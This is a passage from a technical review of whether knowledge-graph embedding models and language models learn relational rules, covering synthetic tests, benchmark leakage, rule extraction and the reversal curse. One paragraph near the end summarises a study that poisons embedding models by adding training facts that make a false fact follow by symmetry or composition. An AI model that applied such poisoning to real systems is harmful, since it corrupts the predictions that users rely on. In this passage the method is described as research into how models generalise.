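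Douglas and his co-authors write that the model learned the triangles "quite well" on all of these graphs. That description fits the first two graphs, but gaps of 0.727 and 0.947 are too large for a relation vector to reliably approximate the sum of two others. They also point out that 0.16 is a quarter of the theoretical maximum despite heavy noise. This is less impressive when compared with a program that follows r₁ and then r₂ from a. On the noisiest graph, that program would reach about four wrong entities on average, but few of them would be among the 500 candidates, so its MRR would still be close to 0.6. The rule remains usable despite the noise, but TransE cannot find vectors that fit all the facts at once.

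The kind of noise matters too. In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues kept the clean triangles and added up to 60,000 random facts, all in a fourth relation. The share of answers ranked first stayed near 0.64 until there were about 5,000 random facts, then declined. The gap stayed small throughout, so the relation vectors still encoded the rule, and the errors came from the entity vectors.

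They noticed that the decline seemed to begin when a large part of the graph became connected, and wondered whether such a component is hard to embed. The two events may coincide less closely than they appear to, because the triangles also connect entities. About 5,000 random facts would connect a large part of the graph on their own, but counting the triangles lowers the threshold to about 2,100. They also offer a more local explanation, that triangles that include random facts become common and may pull the model towards wrong neighbours.

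### When one fact settles a rule

A later synthetic study, Rydel's *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), removes the advantage of closeness. Rydel trains a close relative of TransE on small worlds in which every relation really is a fixed shift. The model minimises the squared distance between a + w and b for each true fact. It uses no false facts, so Rydel pulls a few entities towards fixed positions to keep the vectors from collapsing to one point. In the main tests, all candidates come from the same small structure as the correct answer, so finding the right structure is not enough.

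Rydel first asks when the training facts force the model to obey a rule. A complete triangle is enough if the model fits it exactly, by Kim and Kim's argument that one example fixes a composition rule in TransE. If the only r₃ facts instead concern entities d and e, which occur nowhere else, w₃ can take any value, because the embedding of e can be adjusted to match. More generally, Rydel proves that if some exact solution obeys the rule, all exact solutions obey it precisely when w₁ + w₂ − w₃ is a weighted sum of the training facts' errors, a + w − b. For a triangle, w₁ + w₂ − w₃ is the sum of the premises' errors minus the conclusion's error.

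To test this, Rydel trained models on 72 facts, 64 of them premises, that left the rule open. Each trained model then continued in two copies. One received a single extra r₃ fact, which joined the two ends of a known path, and the other did not. There were three versions of the model. One learned the table of vectors directly, and the others learned it as a product of two or three matrices, which changes the course of learning but not which tables are possible. After 2,000 more passes over the data, the share of held-out conclusions that the models answered correctly was:

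| Version | With the extra fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct table | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| Two matrices | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| Three matrices | 100.0% | 2.6% |

Both copies began with the same vectors and were then trained further on the same 72 facts, so the difference must come from the added fact. This is much stronger evidence of induction than a high score on a random split. It also supports Kim and Kim's argument with evidence from trained models.

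A rule can be slow to learn even when there is enough evidence for it. In another of Rydel's experiments, a single model learned 16 rules from different amounts of evidence. The facts determined all 16, but in the direct version the slowest rule took 21,438 passes to learn, compared with 4,000 for the fastest. A model can therefore seem unable to learn a rule when training has stopped too early.

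Another experiment used two separate grids of entities that shared the same relations. Before training on any fact that joined the grids, the models correctly answered at most one of 80 questions across them, on average. After one joining fact and 30,000 more passes, they correctly answered 78 to 80. The relation vectors were already right before the joining fact was added, but nothing had fixed the position of one grid relative to the other. Learning the joining fact made most models forget at least one of their 24 original premises, though all except one of those models recovered.

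These worlds are as favourable to the model as possible, because they have no exceptions or random facts and exact shifts fit all the data. Rydel leaves open whether the theory applies to relations that are not shifts.

### Why triangles succeed where the fifth family failed

In Trouillon and colleagues' experiment, every model failed on the fifth family, which had no training facts for its 13 target relations. A test triangle in the clean graph is in much the same position. When r₃(a,c) is the test fact, neither a nor c occurs in any r₃ fact in training, and no fact connects them to the complete triangles. Yet TransE ranks c highly. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the reasons below for their different results are analysis, not findings of either study.

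One reason is that the triangle test is much easier. Nearly all the wrong candidates come from other triangles, so closeness is enough to identify the right one. Within the fifth family, knowing that Alice is close to Bob is not enough to tell whether she is his grandmother or his aunt. The frozen model's 0.58 suggests that this difference alone could produce most of the success on the clean graph.

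It can't be the only reason, because Rydel's models succeeded with candidates from the same structure. Those models also had the advantage, as with the triangles, that TransE can fit the data. In a triangle, each relation leads from one subject to one object, and suitable shifts fit all the facts exactly. An exact fit to family data would put siblings at the same point and make mother and father the same relation. TransE can therefore only fit such data approximately, and an approximate fit need not satisfy the composition conditions.

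The number of examples probably matters less for TransE, since one is enough if the fit is exact. The training set contains all the facts for about 1,280 triangles and only four families, but each family has 18 grandmother facts with their premises, so the four families provide 72 examples. For other kinds of model, the number may be decisive. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that language models trained on synthetic facts almost never applied the grandfather rule to new people at one data size, but did so 47.6% of the time with twice as much data.

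Rydel's distinction between too little evidence and too little training helps sort the failures on the fifth family. DistMult, ComplEx and RESCAL had too little evidence, since the example of the two pairs of sisters shows that wrong solutions fit all the training facts. For TransE, the complete families contain the closed paths that would settle the grandmother rule, but no sensible set of vectors fits them all. Of the three differences, this poor fit seems the most likely cause of TransE's failure, while the easy test mostly explains why the triangle scores look so good.

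Two small changes to the triangle graph could test this. Training on four triangles would show whether the number of triangles matters, and giving each b several r₂ objects would show whether fit matters. In both versions, the answer should be ranked only against entities from the same component.

### Rules planted in real graphs

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, combined synthetic and real data. They invented rules, applied them to existing graphs and added the conclusions as new facts. The rules need not make sense. For example, one might state that whoever speaks a language is located in it. Nonsensical rules are useful because a model cannot predict their conclusions from the ordinary meaning of the relations.

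For composition, they chose 200 rules for the graph behind FB15k-237 and 20 for the one behind WN18RR, favouring rules whose premises occur often. They put 80% of the sampled conclusions in the training set and split the rest between validation and testing. All the original facts stayed in the training set, so it contained the premises of every test conclusion. They made false facts by replacing one entity with another that occurs in the same position of the same relation.

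The table gives results for five embedding models and the rule miner AnyBURL. AUC is the chance that a true test fact scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | FB15k-237, AUC | FB15k-237, MRR | WN18RR, AUC | WN18RR, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 86.9% | 0.082 | 99.7% | 0.499 |
| RotatE | 88.1% | 0.163 | 99.0% | 0.842 |
| ComplEx | 68.6% | 0.073 | 84.5% | 0.095 |
| DistMult | 70.4% | 0.082 | 95.4% | 0.647 |
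| BoxE | 90.1% | 0.237 | 99.7% | 0.619 |
| AnyBURL | 91.7% | 0.341 | 99.3% | 0.934 |

TransE and RotatE have higher AUCs than ComplEx and DistMult on both graphs, as we would expect if adding relation vectors helps with composition. But BoxE cannot capture even one composition rule and is still the best embedding model on FB15k-237, so its predictions there must come from something other than composition rules.

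Frequencies are an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues included a baseline that calls a fact true if both of its entities have occurred with the relation before, and its F1 score was only 26% on FB15k-237. Closeness remains a possible explanation, because the two entities in a planted conclusion are at most two steps apart by construction, while those in a false fact are often further apart.

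For rules with two premises about the same pair of entities, Liu and his co-authors made the test harder by including false facts that satisfy only one of the premises. On FB15k-237, the average AUC of eight systems fell from 96.0% with false facts made by random replacement to 85.6% with these harder ones. This method does not work for composition, because each of the rule's two premises contains only one of the entities in the conclusion. False facts about entities that are two steps apart, but joined by the wrong relations, would make the composition test harder.

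### Removing relation information from real graphs

Douglas and colleagues also applied their tests to ogbl-wikikg2, a graph of 2.5 million entities and 17 million facts from Wikidata. Its test facts were added to Wikidata after its training facts. TransE had an MRR of 0.43, and almost the same MRR with frozen relation vectors. When every fact in training and testing had the same relation name, the MRR fell only to 0.36, although the model could no longer distinguish a person's birthplace from their employer.

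*R-GCN* (2022) reports a similar result for graph neural networks. On nine datasets, networks whose relation transformations were frozen at random values classified entities about as well as networks that learned those transformations. The task is different, but the rest of the model again compensated for untrained relation parameters.

Much of the result on ogbl-wikikg2 is explained by the benchmark ranking the correct answer against 500 random entities. Wikidata has about 250 languages, so for a question about which language someone speaks, there is only a 5% chance that the list includes a wrong language. Douglas and colleagues found a wrong candidate of the right kind in only about 10% of test questions. A model that ignores the subject and ranks objects by their frequency with the relation had an MRR of 0.23 for predicting objects. A version with learned vectors reached 0.42, about the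 same as TransE.

They then drew half of the wrong candidates according to those frequencies, so common languages appear on the list when the answer is a language. TransE's MRR fell to 0.13. It was 0.09 with frozen relation vectors and 0.06 with a single relation name. The model uses the relations more than the easier test had shown.

That still doesn't amount to using rules. Removing relation names takes away the frequencies for each relation along with the patterns, and the learned frequency model also had an MRR of 0.13 on the harder test. The other four models give a mixed picture:

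| Model | Random candidates, all relations | Random candidates, one relation | Harder candidates, all relations | Harder candidates, one relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DistMult | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| PairRE | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| RotatE | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

PairRE is the only embedding model that clearly beats the frequency model on the harder test, and it loses most of its score without relation names. DistMult scores slightly higher without them, so anything it learned about individual relations didn't help on this graph.

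On smaller graphs, the effect of removing relation names varied widely. On FB15k, TransE's MRR with the new candidates dropped from 0.81 to 0.30. The new candidates are not always harder than random ones, with which TransE's MRR on FB15k was 0.68. On WN18, ComplEx's MRR with the new candidates dropped only from 0.96 to 0.93, and there the inverse of a test fact often remains in the training set and connects the same two entities. Douglas and his co-authors note that FB15k has by far the most triangles per test fact, about 26 compared with 0.14 for WN18. This would favour motif learning, but FB15k also has the most relations, which makes frequencies more informative too.

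Their test with random facts in new relations is harder to interpret. With twice as many random facts as training facts, MRR on FB15k, measured with the new candidates, fell from 0.82 to 0.27 for ComplEx but only from 0.81 to 0.74 for TransE. They take a large drop as a sign that a model relies on connections. In the triangle experiment, however, random facts in a fourth relation also lowered TransE's accuracy while its relation vectors still held the rule, so a drop may only mean that the entity vectors fit less well.

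Later work supports both alternatives to rules. *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) shows that random candidates make scores too optimistic, and that the effect grows as the number of candidates shrinks. On FB15k-237, its method ruled out 58.4% of all pairings of an entity with a relation's subject or object position, and only four of the excluded pairings were real. A model can thus reject many wrong answers without using any information about the other entity in the question.

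Closeness to the known entity is a strong guide to the right answer on the benchmarks with new entities, which researchers use to test models such as GraIL. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) tested Personalized PageRank, which ranks entities by how often a random walk visits them when it keeps restarting at the known entity. This method ignores relations, yet on some of these benchmarks, including those from WordNet, it nearly matched or beat the best trained models. It was usually much further behind on the original graphs from which these benchmarks come.

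*Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) uses the same benchmarks but gives each test question 50 wrong answers of the right type, so a model asked for an indie rock artist has to rank Oasis above Katy Perry and AC/DC. Type frequencies no longer help, although a model could still choose Oasis because Oasis is closer to indie rock in the graph.

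## What real knowledge graphs and extracted rules show

Most evidence about embedding models comes from random splits of the facts in real graphs. Nobody knows all the rules in these graphs, whereas an experimenter who plants rules knows which conclusions follow from which premises. Researchers long read high scores on random splits as a sign of rule learning. They usually argued that if model A can represent inversion, model B cannot, and A scores higher, then A must have learned inversion. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) write in *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* that researchers widely regard a model's performance as closely tied to the patterns it can capture.

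### Inverse facts in the test set

The benchmarks undermined this argument. About 70% of the test facts in FB15k have an inverse in the training set. When a test question is who directed a film, the training set often already lists the film among that director's works.

Some of this redundancy comes from the way FB15k was made. Freebase records an actor's award for a film as a separate node linked to the actor, the award and the film. Rossi and colleagues explain that the makers of FB15k removed such nodes and linked their neighbours directly to each other. One award therefore became several overlapping facts, which a random split divided between the training and test sets. Most models ranked the correct answer first more often when the original node had more neighbours.

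In 2015 Toutanova and Chen released FB15k-237, which keeps 237 of the 1,345 relations. Its training set contains no fact that directly links the two entities of a test fact, in either direction. Dettmers and colleagues later cut WN18 down to WN18RR, which drops one relation from each inverse pair but keeps the symmetric relations. Rossi and colleagues trained 16 embedding models on all four benchmarks and compared them with the rule miner AnyBURL. Some of the MRRs were:

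| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.848 | 0.349 | 0.949 | 0.458 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.336 | 0.949 | 0.475 |
| DistMult | 0.784 | 0.313 | 0.824 | 0.433 |
| TransE | 0.628 | 0.310 | 0.646 | 0.206 |
| AnyBURL | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.951 | 0.485 |
| Path counts only | 0.559 | 0.153 | 0.937 | 0.380 |

The last row shows a predictor that Rossi and his co-authors built without embeddings. For each relation, they counted which chains of one or two relations connect its subjects to its objects in the training set. A possible fact scores highly if the chains between its two entities resemble the usual ones for its relation. The calculation is slow, so they tested it on only 512 facts per benchmark. On WN18 it did almost as well as the best embedding models, so a high score there requires little more than a record of which entities are already linked and by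 which relations.

Scores are lower on the newer benchmarks because these leave out the inverse facts from which any method could predict most test facts. The scores of AnyBURL, which predicts with explicit rules, fell about as far as those of the embedding model ComplEx, so the drop does not show that embedding models failed to learn rules.

The models may still have learned some rules despite the leakage, since predicting r(a,b) from s(b,a) is a correct use of an inversion rule. But a model could also get the answer from the fact that a and b are linked and the types of thing each relation connects. DistMult probably did this, since it reached 0.784 on FB15k even though it cannot represent the direction of a relation. High scores on FB15k are therefore compatible with learned inversion, but they are very weak evidence for composition.

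### Sorting test facts by rule

An average over all test facts hides which kinds of fact a model predicts well. Meilicke and colleagues (2018) were among the first to break results down by the kind of rule that could produce each fact. They found that TransE, RESCAL and HolE had trouble with some facts that a rule-based system predicted with high precision, while the rule-based system had trouble with others. Rossi and his co-authors highlight the 2018 finding that HolE did surprisingly badly on the symmetric relations in FB15k. Yet HolE had filled in a small symmetric table perfectly in Trouillon and Nickel's synthetic test, which had only one or two relations and 50 entities. Success at that scale evidently does not guarantee success in a graph with 1,345 relations, such as FB15k.

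Rossi and colleagues then sorted the test facts by how well the training data supported them, using the path measure described above with chains of up to three steps. In their small example graph, Harry was born in a place located in Canada, and such a chain accompanies nationality more often than place of work. As a result, nationality(Harry, Canada) has a support of 0.71 and works_in(Harry, Canada) has 0.45.

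Almost all models ranked the correct answer first more often when support was high. Limiting the measure to short chains strengthened this relationship on FB15k and WN18 but weakened it on FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10. So three-step chains helped predict which answers the models would get right on those last three datasets. Models trained on single facts may therefore pick up patterns that span several facts.

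This is still only a correlation. Entities joined by many chains are also close together in the graph, and closeness alone can identify the right answer. A better comparison would match each test fact with another pair of entities joined by as many chains, but of the wrong kind. Rossi and colleagues also found that predictions improved when the training data contained many other subjects with the same answer. Barack Obama's nationality, for example, is easier to predict if many other people in the training set are American. A model can rely on that frequency without using any facts about Obama's birthplace.

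Jin and colleagues sorted facts by mined rules. They ran AMIE3, a later version of AMIE, on the training set of FB15k-237 and kept the rules with high confidence. If AMIE3 had found a symmetry rule for a relation, all test facts of that relation went into the symmetric group, and likewise for the other kinds of rule. The groups overlap because one relation can follow several rules. They contain 26 relations for symmetry, 11 for inversion, 22 for subrelations (including equivalent relations) and 62 for compositions with two premises. The MRRs for five of their seven models were:

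| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Subrelation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.282 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.402 |
| RotatE | 0.277 | 0.590 | 0.485 | 0.407 |
| PairRE | 0.295 | 0.597 | 0.494 | 0.424 |
| DistMult | 0.264 | 0.603 | 0.505 | 0.338 |
| ComplEx | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.247 | 0.339 |

Jin and her colleagues conclude that a model that can represent a pattern in theory does not necessarily do better on it than one that can't. DistMult had the highest score for inversion, and TransE beat RotatE on symmetric relations. Composition was the only pattern on which the models that can represent it in theory did clearly better.

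However, FB15k-237 cannot properly test the other three kinds of rule. Symmetry, inversion and subrelation rules have a premise that links the same two entities as the conclusion, and the training set contains no facts that link the two entities in a test pair. If r(a,b) is a test fact, even a perfect reasoner cannot derive it from r(b,a) without first deriving r(b,a) from other facts. The premises of a composition rule link the two entities through a third, so they can remain in the training set. The theory's prediction was therefore correct for the only group of rules that could be applied directly.

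The evidence for composition is also modest. DistMult's MRR is 16% below TransE's in that group, but it is also about 12% below on the whole test set. ComplEx's overall MRR was only about 0.26 in this study, compared with 0.349 in Rossi and colleagues', so poor training probably explains much of its weakness.

Training choices can easily obscure differences between scoring functions. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) compared 21 models on four datasets and found that performance depended on the combination of scoring function, training approach, loss and explicit inverse relations. These inverse relations are reversed copies of every relation, each with its own embedding. They let even DistMult use different parameters to find the subject and the object of a fact. A model's name therefore does not fully determine which rules it can use in practice.

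### Comparison with explicit rule learners

AnyBURL learns rules by sampling random paths from the training data. It replaces entities on these paths with variables, checks how often each rule holds and keeps those that hold often enough. To answer a query, it ranks each candidate by the most confident rule that predicts it, and breaks ties with the next most confident rule. Some of its rules keep specific entities, so its predictions can also reflect regularities such as "people who live in London speak English".

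Rossi and colleagues found that the rule learner AnyBURL competed well with embedding models. It had the highest MRR on WN18RR, and only ComplEx scored higher on FB15k. Several embedding models beat it on FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10. Overall, neither approach had a clear advantage in accuracy. AnyBURL took between 100 and 1,000 seconds to learn its rules, while the embedding models took from about an hour to 200 or 300 hours to train. Running AnyBURL for 10,000 seconds can improve its results slightly, but producing complete rankings then took too long.

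More recent results have not changed this conclusion much. *SLogic*, published in 2025, describes a rule learner that weights rules differently for each query. For example, someone's birthplace and workplace may both suggest where they live, but the workplace may be the better guide for the head of a technology company. The learner first collects rules from paths in the graph. A neural network then sets each rule's weight based on the facts around the entity in the query.

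According to the paper, SLogic beats all the embedding models in its comparison on WN18RR and YAGO3-10. But the paper takes their scores from earlier publications, and some of these are much lower than the ones that Rossi and colleagues obtained:

| Method and source of score | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLogic | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| AnyBURL, Rossi and colleagues | 0.485 | 0.324 | 0.528 |
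| ComplEx, *SLogic* | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| ComplEx, Rossi and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.349 | 0.576 |
| RotatE, *SLogic* | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| RotatE, Rossi and colleagues | 0.475 | 0.336 | 0.498 |

When the comparison uses the better-trained version of ComplEx, SLogic leads only on WN18RR. AnyBURL also beats SLogic on two of the three graphs. NBFNet does better than all of these methods on FB15k-237, with an MRR of 0.415.

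Ties can distort comparisons with rule learners even more. If no rule applies to a query, all entities score zero, and the evaluator must decide where to rank the correct answer among them. Another rule learner, NCRL, had a published MRR of 0.67 on WN18RR, well above everything in the table, but its evaluation placed the correct answer first among tied candidates. *SLogic* reran NCRL, gave tied answers their average rank, and reported an MRR of 0.27.

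The query-specific weights may still point to a strength of embedding models. Without them, SLogic ranks rules by a cautious estimate of each rule's confidence, which is the same for every query. Adding the weights raised its MRR by 32.3% on WN18RR, 33.8% on YAGO3-10 and 17.6% on FB15k-237. An ordinary rule list has one confidence for each rule, but an embedding model can use everything in an entity's vector. That may help it predict when an unreliable rule applies, although it also makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the rule at all.

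Liu and colleagues found that rule-based systems did best on simple patterns in their graphs with planted rules, but not on complex ones. Some of the complex patterns have branches. In the "diamond" pattern, for example, x is linked to y and z, which are both linked to w. AnyBURL, a rule-based system, generalises from single paths, so it can find only parts of such a rule. This may explain why it did not do best on the complex patterns. All systems did significantly worse on these graphs than on standard benchmarks, even though the conclusions could be deduced.

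### Reading rules out of trained embeddings

If training stores rules in the relation parameters, it should be possible to get them out again. Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the paper that introduced DistMult. Their method, EmbedRule, searches for compositions as follows:

1. Choose a relation for the conclusion, such as nationality.
2. List the sequences of relations that fit it by type. For nationality, the first relation must share some subjects with nationality, the last must share some objects with it, and the relations must connect in the middle.
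3. Combine the parameters of each sequence. For RESCAL and DistMult, multiply the matrices. For TransE, add the vectors.
4. Measure the distance between the result and the parameters of the conclusion relation. Keep at most the 100 nearest sequences, discard those beyond a fixed threshold, and cut the list at the largest gap between successive distances.
5. Turn each remaining sequence into a rule, and rank the rules by how often they hold in the graph.

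For instance, suppose DistMult has learned the vectors (2, 0.5) for "born in city" and (0.6, 2) for "city in country". Multiplying them component by component gives (1.2, 1). Suppose this product is 0.14 from the vector for nationality, (1.1, 0.9), and 1.55 from the vector for "citizen's employer", (−0.3, 1.4). Nationality is closer, so the method outputs the rule that a person born in a city has the nationality of that city's country.

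Adding vectors makes sense for TransE because it represents relations as shifts. Justifying matrix multiplication requires stronger assumptions. Suppose all entity vectors have length 1, multiplying a subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives another vector of length 1, and true facts score about 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product near 1 only if they are nearly equal, so the matrix must take the subject's vector approximately to the object's. Applying two such matrices in turn then takes the vector at the start of a chain approximately to the one at its end.

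Yang and colleagues kept the entity vectors at length 1 but did not impose the other two conditions. Their loss only required true facts to outscore corrupted ones by a margin of 1. They acknowledge in a footnote that the assumptions may not hold, and say the method works surprisingly well anyway.

The test used a part of FB15k with 485,741 facts and 373 relations. The type conditions left 60,020 sequences of two relations and 2,156,391 sequences of three. From these, the method selected about 3,900 rules with two premises and 2,000 with three.

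For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran AMIE on the same training facts. AMIE starts with a conclusion and adds one premise at a time, dropping candidates that cover too few known facts. It found 3,952 two-premise rules of the same form. The researchers applied both sets of rules to the training data and measured what share of the new predictions were in the test set. Because a missing fact may still be true, they also checked each method's top 30 unseen predictions against Wikipedia.

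Over the first 10,000 predictions, the rules from RESCAL's scoring function and from DistMult were consistently more precise than AMIE's. TransE's rules were generally less precise than those from the other two embedding models. For rules with three premises, RESCAL's full matrices did better than DistMult's diagonal ones on the first 1,000 predictions. Extracting the two-premise rules took two minutes, apparently not counting embedding training, while AMIE took nine.

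AMIE missed the rule that a TV programme's language is the official language of its country of origin, but all the matrix-based versions found it. The embeddings must therefore contain useful information about how relations combine, which training produced from individual facts.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from the embeddings. They only reduce 60,020 candidates to about 3,900, and the final ranking uses counts from the graph. Yang and his co-authors did not test a simple baseline that counts how often each of the 60,020 candidates holds and keeps the best 3,900. AMIE prunes its search, so it may have missed rules that a full count would have found.

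Many of the matches could also arise because the relations connect similar types of entities. DistMult's relation vectors cluster by subject, with "film release region" close to "film country". The method combined "film distributor in region" and "region's GDP currency" to predict the currency of a film's budget. The vector for a chain from films to currencies might well be close to that of any other relation between films and currencies, whether or not the rule is reliable.

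The type conditions can also supply information about order and direction that DistMult lacks. Its product of two relations is the same in either order, and it treats each relation as its own inverse. In Freebase, the types often determine which order and direction make sense. But in a family tree, every relation links two people, so the types exclude almost nothing. DistMult would give the same product for "a father's mother" and "a mother's father", and the method would have to rely on counts to tell them apart.

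### Later combinations of rules and embeddings

Later methods mostly use embeddings to guide a search for rules. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes RLvLR, which searches for rules about one conclusion relation at a time. RLvLR removes facts too far from that relation to matter, then trains RESCAL on the rest. Like EmbedRule, it compares a product of relation matrices with the conclusion's matrix. It also averages the vectors of all entities that occur as a relation's subject or object, which shows whether relations connect similar things. Finally, it counts how often each candidate rule holds and how many known conclusions the rule covers.

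RuLES instead generates candidate rules the same way as AMIE and uses an embedding model to help judge them. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings* (2022) describes its main contribution as adding facts that the embedding model rates as likely. The added facts are meant to address a problem with judging rules by counting facts in an incomplete graph, where a good rule can seem unreliable because many of its true conclusions are missing. AMIE handles this problem by counting a predicted language for a person as wrong only if the graph lists some other language for that person.

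IterE uses relation embeddings to calculate the confidence of rules. It then adds the conclusions of high-confidence rules to the training facts and retrains the embeddings. IterE is useful for filling in missing facts, but it is a poor test of whether embeddings learn rules from facts alone, because after the first round the training data include conclusions from explicit rules.

RLvLR did better than EmbedRule in its developers' own tests. But Ławrynowicz and colleagues found little research showing that rule learners guided by embeddings beat those that work without them. In one comparison on FB15k-237, AnyBURL and an improved version, SAFRAN, did better than RLvLR. They caution that the methods may have been tested under different conditions, and that someone who helped develop some of the methods ran the comparison.

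Rules mined from real graphs also have many exceptions, whichever method finds them. The composition rules that AMIE3 found in the three graphs of *CoDEx* (2020) had average confidences between 0.46 and 0.63.

### Does the model use the extracted rules?

Jin and colleagues cite the quality of extracted rules as evidence that embedding models learn relational patterns. But a rule can be true of the graph without producing the model's predictions. In DistMult and RESCAL, the parameters of a rule's conclusion can equal the product of its premises' parameters while the model still gives the conclusion a low score. The extraction method does not test whether the model's predictions follow the extracted rules.

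A model could also use a broader rule than the one extracted. In an example from Liu and his co-authors, a parent who gave birth to someone is that person's mother, but a model might learn that every parent is a mother. It would still rank true mother facts highly, and randomly corrupted test facts would rarely expose the mistake by listing a father as a mother. Relation vectors may not matter much to the predictions, since TransE scored about the same on ogbl-wikikg2 when Douglas and colleagues froze them at random values.

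Jin and colleagues tried to improve the models' results by mixing a trained model's score for each mined rule's conclusion with its score for the premise. Their experiment also helps to show whether the models had learned the rules. For inversion, they mixed the scores of r(a,b) and s(b,a). If RotatE's angles for the two relations were exact opposites, these scores would be identical and mixing them would change nothing. But RotatE's MRR on the inversion group rose from 0.590 to 0.644, and PairRE's rose from 0.597 to 0.676.

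The trained models therefore did not satisfy the inversion conditions exactly, even for rules with high confidence. The DistMult result is consistent with this reasoning. DistMult always gives a fact and its mirror the same score, so its MRR on the symmetric group should not have changed, and it stayed at 0.264. For composition, adding the score of a two-step path raised MRR by at most 0.002 in any model. The direct scores may already have contained the same information, or the path scores may have been too inaccurate to help. Jin and colleagues suspect that errors grow over two steps.

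The most direct test is to change the premises and see whether the prediction changes. Rydel did this in synthetic worlds, where adding a single fact that settled a rule made models far more accurate on that rule's held-out conclusions. The two versions of the Freebase benchmark allow a rough equivalent of this test on real graphs. The FB15k training set often contains a symmetric test fact with its two entities swapped, while the FB15k-237 training set never does. Rossi and colleagues found that TransE and some similar models had trouble with symmetric relations on FB15k, while RotatE did much better. On FB15k-237, all models did very badly on symmetric relations.

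This is what we would expect if RotatE's correct predictions on FB15k depended on the mirror facts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those facts, because FB15k-237 also lacks many other facts and relations. Its makers removed every direct link between the two entities, so the models lost evidence that the entities were close, as well as the premise of the symmetry rule.

In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to make models rank a true fact lower by raising the score of a false competitor. They added training facts from which the competitor would follow by symmetry, inversion or composition, and then retrained the models. Additions based on symmetry worked for all four models on both graphs they tested. This is stronger evidence of rule learning than a benchmark score, because adding premises changed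 the predictions.

However, the added mirror fact also links the two entities directly, which could raise the competitor's score without any rule. To test this, an experimenter could instead link the same entities through an unrelated relation. If the competitor's score rose just as much, closeness would be enough to explain the result. The same control would work for extracted compositions. For the rule about birthplace and nationality, an experimenter could remove a person's city of birth from one copy of the training data, and an equally informative link between the same person and city from another. Removing the birthplace should have a larger effect than removing the other link only if the model uses the rule.

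## Whether language models trained on facts show the same behaviour

A language model learns facts from sentences, such as "Bob's mother is Eve". Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Each time Eve's name occurs, the lower layers usually build a vector for her from the tokens of her name, rather than using a stored one.

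### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about celebrities. One set gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". After training, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of these descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of the names. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Including other facts in both orders didn't help. GPT-4 had a milder problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact that was in its prompt.

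Part of this failure arises even when no inversion rule is needed. In a latent factor model, the same score for mother(Eve, Bob) is used to answer both "Who is Bob's mother?" and "Whose mother is Eve?". A language model has no such shared score. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B.

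Other training methods let models recall facts in the reverse direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token.

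Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave models far more evidence that relations are reversible. Their synthetic data had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training set contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sentences, leaving out only the reversed versions of 200 facts. Models trained to predict the next token still scored near 0% on the 200 missing sentences, while models trained to fill in blanks scored 100%.

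Coda-Forno and his co-authors conclude that the successful models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, because the internal vectors for the two are far apart. But RESCAL would give a similar result even if it satisfied the inversion condition exactly. The researchers compared the vectors that the models use to predict the answer, and these should differ when one answer is Bob and the other is Eve.

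Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, came closest to the latent factor setting. They gave each entity and relation its own learned vector instead of a name, and trained standard transformers to predict the object of each fact. The training data included facts about one group of entities in both directions. For a second group, with no links to the first, it included each fact in one randomly chosen direction, and the models were tested on the other. The MRR was between 0.81 and 0.98 across models with 1 to 18 layers and first groups of 2,500 to 100,000 entities. So transformers can learn inversion from one set of entities and apply it to another.

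It is not clear why Coda-Forno's next-token models failed with so many examples. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps on bare facts, whereas Coda-Forno and his co-authors put random tokens around theirs.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names make reversal harder. First, a transformer forms an entity's vector in its lower layers when the entity is the subject and in its upper layers when it is the predicted object, and nothing ensures that the two vectors match. CP has the same weakness because it stores separate subject and object vectors for each entity. Second, names can interfere with each other. If a layer produces the vectors for two entities from activations α and β, a training step meant to change one vector also changes the other, in proportion to αᵀβ. This product is zero in a latent factor model, because each entity has its own stored vector, but it can be large for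 names with similar tokens.

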